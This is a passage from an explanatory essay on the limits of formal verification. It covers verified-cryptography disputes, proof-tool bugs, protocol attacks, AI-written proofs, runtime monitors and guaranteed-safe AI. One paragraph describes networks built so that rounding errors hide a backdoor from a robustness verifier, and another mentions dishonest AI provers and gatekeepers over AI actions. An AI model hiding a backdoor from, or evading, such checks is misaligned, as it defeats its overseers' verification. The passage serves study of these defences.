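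Bhargavan is the chief research scientist of Cryspen, the company behind a newer library, libcrux, which became the subject of a dispute in February 2026. libcrux includes ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM compresses numbers from 0 to 3328 into d bits and later expands them again. The standard expands a compressed number y to 3329y/2<sup>d</sup>, rounded to the nearest whole number. A program can do this by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

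⌊(3329y + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>⌋

The formal specification of decompression in libcrux added 1664 instead of 2<sup>d−1</sup>. Adding 1664 is correct for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gives 832 instead of the correct answer, 0.

Symbolic Software reported the error in *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*. The specification disagrees with the standard on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. The firm says the same of d = 11, the only other value it lists, but in that case the two formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including zero.

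The program itself used the right constant, so this error did not put users at risk. But a proof that the program met the specification should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, nobody noticed because the project's settings made the proof tool accept that module's proofs without checking them, while Cryspen's documentation listed the module as verified.

Bhargavan's article, published before this finding, said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. It also said that the guarantees cover only verified modules, that libcrux was still in pre-release, and that Cryspen was making its documentation more precise. Symbolic Software objected that the article left out four of the six vulnerabilities reported earlier, including one in a related library, hpke-rs, that could reveal encrypted messages.

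Both sides have commercial interests. Cryspen's reputation depends on its verified code. Symbolic Software sells security services and later released a competitor to hpke-rs. These interests are a reason to be cautious about each side's account of the other's motives, but anyone can check the constant with a calculator.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), a paper from Symbolic Software, counts thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these, a byte-order error, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, but large differences in how the two projects documented their limits and whether they routinely ran their proofs. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) extends the criticism to Hax, the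 tool that translates Cryspen's Rust programs into the language of the proofs. Bhargavan had already named Hax among the things users have to trust.

Bhargavan reports in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography* that Cryspen's work on the ML-KEM proofs also uncovered KyberSlash, a leak through the time that division takes, which others had missed in their own implementations. The check that catches such leaks examines the source code, so it misses those that a compiler introduces.

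### When the tool or the arithmetic differs from the model

Proof tools contain errors too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an error in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If a program requests one byte at an astronomically large position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's optional native_decide command proves statements by running compiled code. The firm used it to obtain the compiled result, then combined that with the definition's result to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Lean then accepted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem based on this contradiction.

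The core checker had worked correctly. The command adds the compiler to the trusted computing base, and Lean lists this extra assumption when a user asks which axioms a proof uses. Serious projects rely on the command. For example, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) includes it in a published list of trust assumptions.

Arithmetic causes a subtler mismatch, because computers store floating-point numbers to limited precision. In the usual 64-bit format, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> is 0 instead of 1, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 2 apart. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* warns that a proof about a neural network is irrelevant if it treats floating-point numbers as real numbers.

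*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that rounding errors can mislead a verifier whose answers about robustness were supposed to be exact. The team built networks in which rounding errors hid a backdoor, a trigger in the input that changes the network's answer. The verifier missed the backdoor and reported far more robustness than the networks had. Adding very small changes to the networks' weights defeated this attack, but the team expected that others were possible. The networks were built to deceive the verifier, so the result does not show how often rounding invalidates a proof about an ordinary network.

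### Attackers look for the excluded case

Engineers can estimate how often a runway is flooded and use the figure as δ in the ε + δ bound, but such an estimate doesn't hold against an attacker, who can make the excluded condition occur every time. The error in Lean's runtime affects only the 24 largest of the 2<sup>64</sup> possible values of n. If sizes were random, about one file in 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> would trigger it. Even after a billion files had opened safely, someone could still trigger the error by deliberately writing one of those 24 values into a file.

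A proof that covers every input is more valuable in security than in almost any other field. Apple's verification of corecrypto, the cryptographic library on more than 2.5 billion devices, found a missing step in an early version of a digital signature program. In rare cases, the omission could let numbers exceed their expected range and produce wrong output. According to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026), conventional testing would probably have missed the error, which Apple fixed before release.

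A security proof also needs an attacker model, a description of what the attacker can do. The classic example of a model that allowed too little concerns a protocol that Needham and Schroeder published in 1978. It lets two people, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity over a network. Anyone can encrypt a message for Bob, but only Bob can read it, and the same goes for Alice. The central part has three messages:

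1. Alice sends Bob a new random number, N<sub>A</sub>, and her name, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob sends back N<sub>A</sub> with a new random number of his own, N<sub>B</sub>, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends back N<sub>B</sub>, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read N<sub>A</sub>, so Alice concludes that the reply came from him. Only Alice could have read N<sub>B</sub>, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her.

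Needham and Schroeder's protocol allowed for an intruder who could copy, alter and replay any message on the network. In 1989 Burrows, Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in *A Logic of Authentication*, using a formal system for reasoning about what each participant may believe. They stated that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants.

Lowe (1995), in *An Attack on the Needham–Schroeder Public-Key Authentication Protocol*, considered exactly that case. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Mallory, who is a legitimate user of the network but dishonest:

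1. Alice sends Mallory N<sub>A</sub> and her name, encrypted for Mallory.
2. Mallory decrypts the message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on, pretending to be Alice.
3. Bob replies with N<sub>A</sub> and N<sub>B</sub>, encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read this, but passes it to her.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply and returns N<sub>B</sub>, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory now knows N<sub>B</sub> and sends it to Bob, encrypted for him.

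Bob believes he is talking to Alice. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two numbers as proof of identity, Mallory can order a transfer from Alice's account. Nobody has broken the encryption, and Alice and Bob have both followed the rules.

Lowe repaired the protocol by adding Bob's name to Bob's reply. Alice, who expects a reply from Mallory, then sees the wrong name and stops. In 1996 Lowe gave a model checker a version of the protocol in which the intruder could also take part as an ordinary user, and the tool found the attack automatically. Changing the attacker model, rather than improving the proof, revealed an attack that had been possible for 17 years.

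Lowe's model still assumed that nobody can break the encryption. Proofs about protocols usually need this kind of assumption, and it can be false without anyone knowing. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed and were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not publish the details, so outsiders cannot yet tell which proofs are affected. But any proof that relied on the strength of that mathematics had a false premise from the beginning, even if the system it covered had run for years without a known attack.

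### What cheaper proofs change

Proofs about real software used to take teams of experts years. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had verified core parts of Signal's encryption in four weeks. The agents worked on compiled machine code, so the result does not depend on the compiler. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) gives the output as about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, while the summary of the company's own announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million".

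Nobody has to read those lines, because Lean's core checks every proof. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) explain in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that a mistaken or dishonest AI system therefore cannot get a false proof accepted. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines in the Signal work that define the security goals and the processor's instructions. There is only one such line for every 250 lines of proof, but an error in them could undermine all the rest. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* similarly leaves most of the proof writing to AI agents, while human reviewers judge whether the specification is right, whether it covers the right properties, and what the result takes on trust.

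Human experts reviewed every specification for Signal, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into test copies of the program, and the system proved that each copy was insecure. This is a useful precaution against empty specifications, such as the one a language model wrote for a document-retrieval agent in Moon and Varshney's work.

Accounts of the result can easily omit its limits. The agents verified a small test program linked to Signal's library, and only for conversations between two people. The work excluded key generation, although an attacker who can predict the keys does not need to break anything else. The most detailed proofs concern attackers without quantum computers and make assumptions about the underlying cryptography. ETV Bharat nevertheless reported in its headline that the work proved the encryption of WhatsApp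 as well as Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes earlier verified programs, including seL4, as "in practical terms, bulletproof", with only a brief qualification about the inputs they control.

Reducing the work that proofs require should help most with code that engineers left unverified because of the effort involved, such as lean-zip's archive reader or seL4's boot code. It also makes it practical to repeat a proof whenever the program changes. It does little to establish whether assumptions about hardware or attackers hold. AI has also made it easier to look for the conditions that a proof excludes. For example, an agent found both lean-zip bugs in less than a day.

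### How often models write the right specification

If AI systems also write the specifications, the remaining human task is to check them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models write correct specifications. The researchers took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked six models to turn each English problem statement into a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs.

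A right specification has to accept every valid input and correct output and reject all others. One of the paper's examples is a search for the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. It illustrates four ways to go wrong:

- The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it rejects the valid list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30].
- The precondition checks only the length of the list, so it accepts the unsorted list [3, 2, 3].
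- The postcondition does not allow the answer −1, which is correct when the number is absent.
- The postcondition accepts any position that contains the number, even if it is not the first.

With the first mistake, a program could pass verification and still fail on every list with repeated numbers.

To detect such mistakes, the team converted the specifications into programs and ran them on test cases. Many of the tests were "hacks" from the site, inputs that competitors devise to break one another's solutions. The team counted a specification as correct only if it passed every test.

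| Model | Accepted everything it should | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Each model had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. The last three, whose weights anyone can download, often produced specifications that did not compile. All six are older than the Gemini 4 agents that worked on Signal, so current models may well do better.

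The gap between the columns shows why examples of correct behaviour are not enough to check a specification. Nearly a fifth of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted everything they should but also accepted something wrong. The model could write a working program for 153 of the 187 problems examined for which it had written a wrong specification, so its errors were not simply failures to understand the problems.

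Asking a model to review a specification helps only partly. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own faulty specifications, it approved 49.

Specifications of Codeforces problems are also unusually easy to check. The problem statements give exact limits on the inputs, and years of competition have produced an average of 76 invalid inputs or wrong outputs per problem that a correct specification should reject. Nobody has a comparable collection for a goal such as "messages stay private". For Signal, the closest equivalent was the two old bugs that the team reintroduced.

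## Noticing in operation that an assumption has failed

Reviewers can look for an error in a specification before anyone runs the program, because the error is there from the start. An assumption about the environment may be true when engineers write it and become false during operation, when a runtime monitor can check it.

Engineers have to do more than choose which conditions to monitor, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what they should specify for each one. The entries for the braking car might be as follows.

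| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Full braking slows the car by at least 6.7 m/s² |
| Signal and update rate | Estimate of road grip from a camera, ten times a second |
| Rule for deciding that the assumption has failed | Estimate below 6.7 m/s² in ten readings in a row |
| Response and deadline | Slow to 16 m/s within 2 seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | Remote operator |

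*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests using language models to turn requirements, contracts and counterexamples into candidate monitoring rules.

### Deriving an assumption that sensors can check

Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, proposes starting with the system's controller and sensors and deriving from them an assumption about the environment that guarantees the requirement. Engineers usually start instead with a model of the environment and ask whether the system can cope with it. The weakest sufficient assumption would be ideal, but it is no use in operation if no sensor can check it. Seshia therefore also requires that a program can check the assumption quickly and that the assumption fails well before the requirement does, so that the system has time to respond.

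The requirement also has to change, because "never hit any object" covers objects that the sensors have not detected. Seshia replaces it with a condition on detected objects over a short period. The replacement is sound only if it implies the original requirement in every environment that fits the description of the sensors.

In Seshia's example, an automated car travels at 20 m/s past a line of slow cars in the next lane, any of which may pull out. It can stop within 40 metres, and its laser sensor measures the other cars' positions and speeds perfectly. Only two of the slow cars, A and B, are close enough to matter. If every car is 2 metres wide and in the middle of a 3-metre lane, A or B would have to move 1 metre sideways to hit the automated car. Seshia assumes that A moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and B at less than 0.5 m/s. The automated car checks this assumption every few milliseconds.

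Seshia's figures are too generous because they allow 2 seconds for the stop, while a car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 metres takes 4. A neighbour drifting sideways at 0.3 m/s would pass the check but could cross the gap in 3.3 seconds, before the car has stopped. Seshia calls deriving such assumptions by hand tedious, and this error suggests it is also unreliable.

For small models, a tool can find the moves that should trigger a warning. In another example, a car must keep the car ahead in sight or warn its driver in time to take over. The tool builds a graph of all the ways other cars can force a failure, then looks for a set of moves whose exclusion would cut every path from the start to a failure. It considers only cuts at least T steps before any failure, which guarantees T steps of warning. A larger T gives the driver more time, but the car also hands over control in more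 situations that would have ended well without a handover. The method does not scale to large models, and its description of the sensors is very simple.

When a neural network supplies the information, proving that it always meets the weakest assumption is infeasible, so *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* uses a monitor to check the network's outputs against the assumption during operation.

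### Checking whether the world fits the model

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether each observed step is one that the verified model allows. If it is, the proof about the model covers that step. A monitor that checked the requirement itself, such as a water tank's maximum level, would detect a violation only after the tank had overflowed.

Their example is a tank whose level x must stay between 0 and m. A controller chooses the flow f at least once every ε seconds, and the model requires

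−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, contains 9.5, and has a controller that runs once a second. The controller may then add at most 0.5 litres per second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The controller monitor checks the chosen flow before the valves move. It would reject 0.6 litres per second.
- The model monitor checks that the new level equals the old level plus the flow multiplied by the time. After one second at 0.3 litres per second, the level should be 9.8 litres. If the reading is 9.9, water may be coming from somewhere else, or the sensor may be wrong.
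- The prediction monitor checks what could happen before the next decision if the world departs from the model by a limited amount. If up to 0.1 litres per second might leak in, a flow of 0.5 could bring the level to 10.1, so this monitor rejects it.

When a check fails, a verified fallback action replaces the controller's choice. The prediction monitor is needed because the model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Engineers also have to allow some slack in the expected level, because the model ignores effects such as disturbances in the pipes.

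The theorem prover KeYmaera X derives the monitors' formulas from the model and proves that the model allows any step that passes. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes using the monitors around a controller that learns by trial and error, so that engineers don't have to verify the learning program. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of their state.

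Because the model monitor checks the water level and not what caused it, it can detect extra water from a source nobody thought of. But the guarantee of a safe fallback holds only if there is a limit on how far the world can depart from the model. If water could pour in at any rate, the tank might overflow between two readings.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The fallback action comes from an older design called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller backs up a complex one that nobody can verify. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, while verified software prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the final answer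 is correct whatever the fast program does.

A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list because there may be no way to tell whether the command is correct. Simplex therefore accepts a command if the simple controller could still recover from the state it leads to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. Its secondary controller uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747 and used for more than 25 years, and the aircraft should stay within the conditions those laws can handle. Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for.

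This protects against bad commands, but not necessarily against changes in the environment. Suppose a complex planner drives the car, and a simple, trusted controller can only brake. The planner may continue as long as full braking would stop the car within the 40 metres it can see. If the calculation assumes braking at 8 m/s², a speed of 20 m/s is allowed. On the slippery road, the simple controller takes over when an obstacle appears and brakes as designed, but the car hits the obstacle at 12.6 m/s because both the planner and the simple controller depended on the assumed 8 m/s².

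A ModelPlex monitor could compare the car's deceleration with the model, but it would detect the slippery road only once the car was braking hard.

### Detection has to come before the hazard

Suppose instead that the car can recognise a slippery surface by camera. On a road that allows 4 m/s², its safe speed is 16 m/s, but it arrives at 20 m/s. The monitor needs one second to recognise the surface, during which the car travels 20 metres. The car then slows at 2 m/s², which takes two seconds and

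(20² − 16²)/(2 × 2) = 36 metres

The car therefore travels 56 metres on the slippery surface without the guarantee. If an obstacle comes into view at the start of this stretch, the car hits it at 12.6 m/s, the same speed as without a monitor.

The monitor is still worth having, because on a slippery stretch 2 kilometres long it reduces the unprotected distance from 2,000 metres to 56. To remove the gap altogether, the car needs evidence of the surface before reaching it. It must slow to 16 m/s by the time it is 8 metres from the slippery stretch, because it will travel that far before its brakes act. It therefore needs the evidence 20 + 36 + 8 = 64 metres before the stretch, perhaps from a better camera or a warning sent by another car.

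Software agents face the same problem, but with no time to intervene once an action has begun. *Agents as Software* (2026) distinguishes violations that an agent can recover from, such as relying on stale data, from irreversible ones. A monitor can make the agent refresh its data or plan again, but no later step can recall an email or undo the disclosure of a secret, so such actions have to be checked beforehand.

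A monitor may also have to predict beyond the next action. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes simulated motorway tests with faulty commands that were safe for the vehicle but made its mission impossible. Conventional safety checks missed these faults. A monitor that predicted the resulting states before allowing each command improved the success rate if detection came early and the fallback worked.

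### Assumptions that only statistics can check

A single reading can show that a tank is too full, but not that the assumption of "no distribution shift" is false, because that assumption concerns the pattern of many readings.

Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error limits to the output of a predictor such as a neural network, assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to set the limits. Suppose a network estimates the distance to obstacles from images. Engineers take 99 images not used for training, measure the true distances, and rank the network's 99 errors by size. If the 95th smallest error is 4 metres, they attach "plus or minus 4 metres" to every later estimate. If the assumption holds, the error on the next image will be within this limit with a probability of at least 95%.

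This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the limit. With n calibration images and a permitted failure rate α, engineers use the error in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. They don't need to know how the network works or what pattern its errors follow.

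The 95% guarantee is an average over all the images the source produces. If 3% of them show fog and the network is badly wrong about every one, the guarantee can still hold. For a car that spends an hour in fog, the new images no longer come from the same source, so the ranking argument fails and the guarantee no longer applies. Li and colleagues point out that nobody can then trust the confidence that conformal monitoring provides. The estimates may still be good, since some changes, such as snow on distant hills, don't make a nearby lorry harder to locate.

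The car can measure distances more accurately as it gets closer, so it could look for such a shift by recording how often its earlier estimates were wrong by more than 4 metres. Suppose the errors are independent and fog raises the failure rate from 5% to 20%.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm at 5% | Chance of detecting the rise to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 failures in 20 obstacles | 0.3% | 37% |
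| At least 12 failures in 100 obstacles | 0.4% | 99% |

The second rule is reliable, but the car has to pass 100 obstacles before applying it. A statistical monitor of this kind is more useful for deciding when a company should withdraw a fleet from foggy roads than for deciding when a car should brake.

### How accurate the monitors are

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) measures how well monitors of assumptions predict safety. It studies two systems controlled by neural networks, a car that has to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that has to follow a pipeline. The proof for each system relies on two assumptions, about matters such as the starting state and whether the system moves as the model describes. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds, and the paper combines the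 two estimates, for instance by multiplying them.

The table shows two measures. The first is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. The second is the monitor's worst overconfidence. The team sorted the scores into ten bands and found the most, in percentage points, by which a band's average score exceeded the proportion of its cases that were safe.

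| Monitor | Hill car: ranking | Hill car: overconfidence | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 46 | 0.80 | 32 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 44 | 0.66 | 32 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 18 | 0.82 | 18 |

Combining the monitors helped, especially by reducing overconfidence, but when the combined monitor reported 80%, the true figure might have been as low as 62%. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but made the scores too low on average.

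The hill car's first monitor scored 0.99 at detecting whether its assumption held, but only 0.70 at predicting safety, because the other assumption also mattered and a run can end safely after an assumption fails. However, Ruchkin and colleagues proved that if the assumptions are sufficient for safety, a monitor's overconfidence about safety cannot exceed its overconfidence about the assumptions.

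### Keeping the safety argument up to date

Monitors can also inform the people responsible for a system. Continuous assurance means updating a system's safety case throughout its use. It is related to the "dynamic safety cases" that *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) traces to Denney and colleagues. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework that links each claim in the safety case to its proofs and monitors. If a monitor detects a violated assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim reopens for review and engineers repeat the proofs or tests that support it. The team has implemented only the design stage, so how well the rest works is not yet known.

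Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show why the records should distinguish between situations. They tested a detector on labelled driving images, and it found 65% of the 24,650 people in them. It also found 65% in clear daylight, but 58% on rainy nights and 5 out of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method estimates the detector's success rate in such fog at 25% and marks the estimate as uncertain because it rests on few cases. An engineer could use this to exclude those conditions from the ODD until there is more evidence.

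The method depends on recognising the situation correctly. When the team deliberately moved results from clear days into the record for fog, the detector appeared better in fog than it was. Even a few misplaced results had a visible effect because the record was small. The images also came with labels showing where the people were, but on a real road a missed pedestrian is recorded only if another sensor or a later image reveals the mistake.

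### What monitors cannot settle

Monitors also rely on assumptions. In *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) note that data usually reach a program through an input library, which may change the data's format. So before the system goes into use, they also prove that an alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists other ways monitors fail, including stale information, wrong thresholds and so many alerts that people stop responding.

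Adding a second monitor to check the first would raise the same problem again, but the first can still reduce the risk. If an assumption fails on one trip in 100 and the monitor misses a tenth of these failures, one trip in 1,000 has an undetected failure. This calculation doesn't hold if the same fog that hides the obstacle also blinds the monitor, which may then miss nearly every failure. A monitor is most useful when it relies on different sensors and assumptions from the system it checks. In the study of the debris-catching arm described in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, runtime monitors detected faults that engineers had injected, but this is evidence only about the kinds of fault they thought to inject.

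Sensors cannot detect some failed assumptions. If two situations produce identical readings, a monitor must produce the same output in both, even if the assumption holds in only one. For example, a car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² slows in the same way on dry and slippery roads, so its motion doesn't show whether it could brake at 8 m/s². Engineers can add a temperature or rain sensor, have the car test its brakes briefly on an empty road, or make it drive at 16 m/s until it has evidence of good grip. These remedies add expense, discomfort or delay, and they work only for assumptions that somebody has thought of. They also help little against an eavesdropper who learns a secret from a processor's timing, since the victim's computer may record nothing unusual.

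The third difficulty is that a monitor may raise the alarm in time and still have no safe action to offer.

### Leaving the operating domain

If snow begins during a trip, the city shuttle from the earlier example leaves its ODD. The vehicle should then reach what J3016, the standard that defines the ODD, calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3, the system asks a person to take over. If that person needs ten seconds, a car at 20 m/s travels 200 metres, so the system has to ask well before the car reaches the edge of the ODD. A Level 4 system such as the shuttle's must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help.

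The shuttle might drive slowly to the next stop, pull over, or halt in its lane. Pulling over is usually better than halting in traffic, but it requires working steering, a free space and a clear view of the roadside. The fault or the weather may have left the shuttle without one of these.

Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog becomes a stationary obstacle like the one in the earlier example, which the next car hit at about 15.5 m/s. A level crossing is an even worse place to stop. In San Francisco, the robotaxis that waited at dark traffic lights were each behaving cautiously, but together they blocked the streets. A drone cannot stop in mid-air and wait for help, so engineers designed a mine-inspection drone, another case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, to be able to retrace its path and land.

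Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a robot that patrols a nuclear store. If the radiation exceeds a first threshold, the robot slows down. Above a second, it halts, ignores its operator's commands and waits for someone to retrieve it. Halting keeps it from wandering off, but leaves it where the radiation is highest and may bring a person there too. A model checker can verify "the robot halts", which is a specification of behaviour, but whether halting minimises the risk depends on conditions in the store.

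A fallback needs its own guarantee, based on weaker assumptions than those that have just failed. Pulling over with a deceleration of 2 m/s² may work on snow, but an emergency stop that needs 6.7 m/s² will not. In some situations, such as a sudden loss of all grip on a hill, no action is safe, and the only protection is to avoid getting into them.

### Guarantees that weaken gradually

Monitoring checks whether an assumption holds or fails, and changes the system's behaviour when it fails. Engineers can also design a system so that small deviations from the assumption do little harm, even if nothing detects them. The guarantee then gives an upper limit on the harm for each size of deviation.

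For the car that detects an obstacle at 40 metres, the impact speed depends on the deceleration a that the road allows. At 20 m/s, 30 metres remain when braking starts, so the impact speed is √(400 − 60a), or zero if the car stops in time. At 16 m/s, 32 metres remain, and the impact speed is √(256 − 64a), or again zero if the car stops in time.

| Deceleration the road allows | Impact speed, driving at 20 m/s | Impact speed, driving at 16 m/s |
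|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | stops in time | stops in time |
| 6.5 m/s² | 3.2 m/s | stops in time |
| 6 m/s² | 6.3 m/s | stops in time |
| 4 m/s² | 12.6 m/s | stops just in time |
| 3 m/s² | 14.8 m/s | 8.0 m/s |
| 2 m/s² | 16.7 m/s | 11.3 m/s |

The slower car relies on a weaker assumption and also does less harm when that assumption fails. For both cars, though, impact speed rises steeply once braking falls even slightly below the assumed value. For the faster car, a shortfall of only 2.5%, from 6.67 to 6.5 m/s², already means a collision at 11 km/h.

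The slower car needs no monitor for this protection and has no 56-metre gap, but it drives more slowly even on dry roads, which adds about two minutes to a 10-kilometre trip. A monitored car can drive at 20 m/s unless the road is not dry. Seshia's proposal combines the two approaches. When the monitor detects a failed assumption, the system switches to a degraded mode with a weaker specification that it can still meet.

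Gradual weakening covers only the deviations that engineers included in the calculation. The table varies road grip but keeps the detection distance at 40 metres. If the sensors miss the obstacle altogether, neither car brakes, and the cars hit it at 20 and 16 m/s.

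## The dispute over guarantees for advanced AI based on world models

The braking car has one kind of accident to avoid, and a few quantities determine whether it does. An AI system that runs a power grid or designs medicines can affect the world in many more ways, and its developers may be unable to predict what it will do. Some researchers nevertheless want the same kind of guarantee for such systems, which would be a proof, relative to a model of the world, that their effects will be acceptable.

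Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called building such systems the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). A year later, they and 15 other researchers published a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It describes a family of approaches, some of which offer less than a proof.

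### Three components and a gatekeeper

Every approach in the family has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, so engineers can use it to predict what would happen if the system produced a given output. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In Jackson's terms, the world model is E and the safety specification is the requirement R. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that without a world model, engineers could verify only how outputs depend on inputs, but they often want to verify how outcomes in the world depend on those inputs.

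Suppose an AI system proposes heater settings for an industrial tank that must never exceed 90 °C. According to the world model, full power raises the temperature by 1 to 3 degrees a minute, and the tank never gets warmer with the heater off. When the tank is at 80 °C, the AI system proposes three minutes at full power. Under this model, the temperature can reach at most 89 °C, so the plan can be proved to stay within the limit, and a program called a gatekeeper passes it to the heater. The gatekeeper would reject a four-minute plan because the tank might reach 92 °C.

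Nobody has to understand how the AI system arrived at its plan. Moon and Varshney's framework also checks each action without examining the AI model, but its rules concern the action itself, such as which file the agent reads. The tank's gatekeeper checks what the action will do to the tank, so it needs the heating rates.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, without considering how hard they are to achieve.

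| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | No model, or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Machine-generated causal models that people test (2) or fully audit (3) | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physical laws (4); a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Safety specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or plain language that an AI system interprets | Hand-written conditions for a few properties (3); logic in which neural networks recognise some concepts (4); AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Hand-written conditions for comprehensive safety (6); everything people might want (7) |
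| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or increasingly thorough tests (0–5) | Searches that would cover every input if they ran for ever (6–7) or whose coverage so far is known (8) | A sound limit on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

A program that sorts a list could reach level 5 for its world model, because the definition of a sorted list does not depend on the state of the world. The tank could not reach level 5, because in some possible world it heats up by 50 degrees a minute. A strong guarantee requires a verifier of at least level 8.

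Within one system, engineers might describe the sensors very rigorously and the users much less so. They can write models of aircraft controls by hand, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of an economy or an ecosystem will have to come from machine learning. They suggest, among other options, having language models write the world model as a program that people can read. They say the main difficulty would be making the program's predictions accurate.

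### Uncertainty about the model

The range of 1 to 3 degrees a minute is an example of nondeterminism. The model allows every value in the range without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to check them all. Dalrymple and colleagues propose modelling people this way, because a model that predicted human behaviour accurately would amount to a general AI. The tank's model could let an operator open or close any valve at any time instead of predicting which one.

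Engineers can also assign probabilities to several models. Suppose that, based on the data, they assign 95% to the model above and 5% to one in which the tank may heat up by 4 degrees a minute. The three-minute plan is safe under the first model, but under the second the tank may reach 92 °C, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 95%. This approach helps only if at least one of the models is roughly correct.

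The proposal also allows for the possibility that the model is simply wrong. If it is wrong with a probability of at most q at each step, a plan that is safe relative to the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − q)ⁿ

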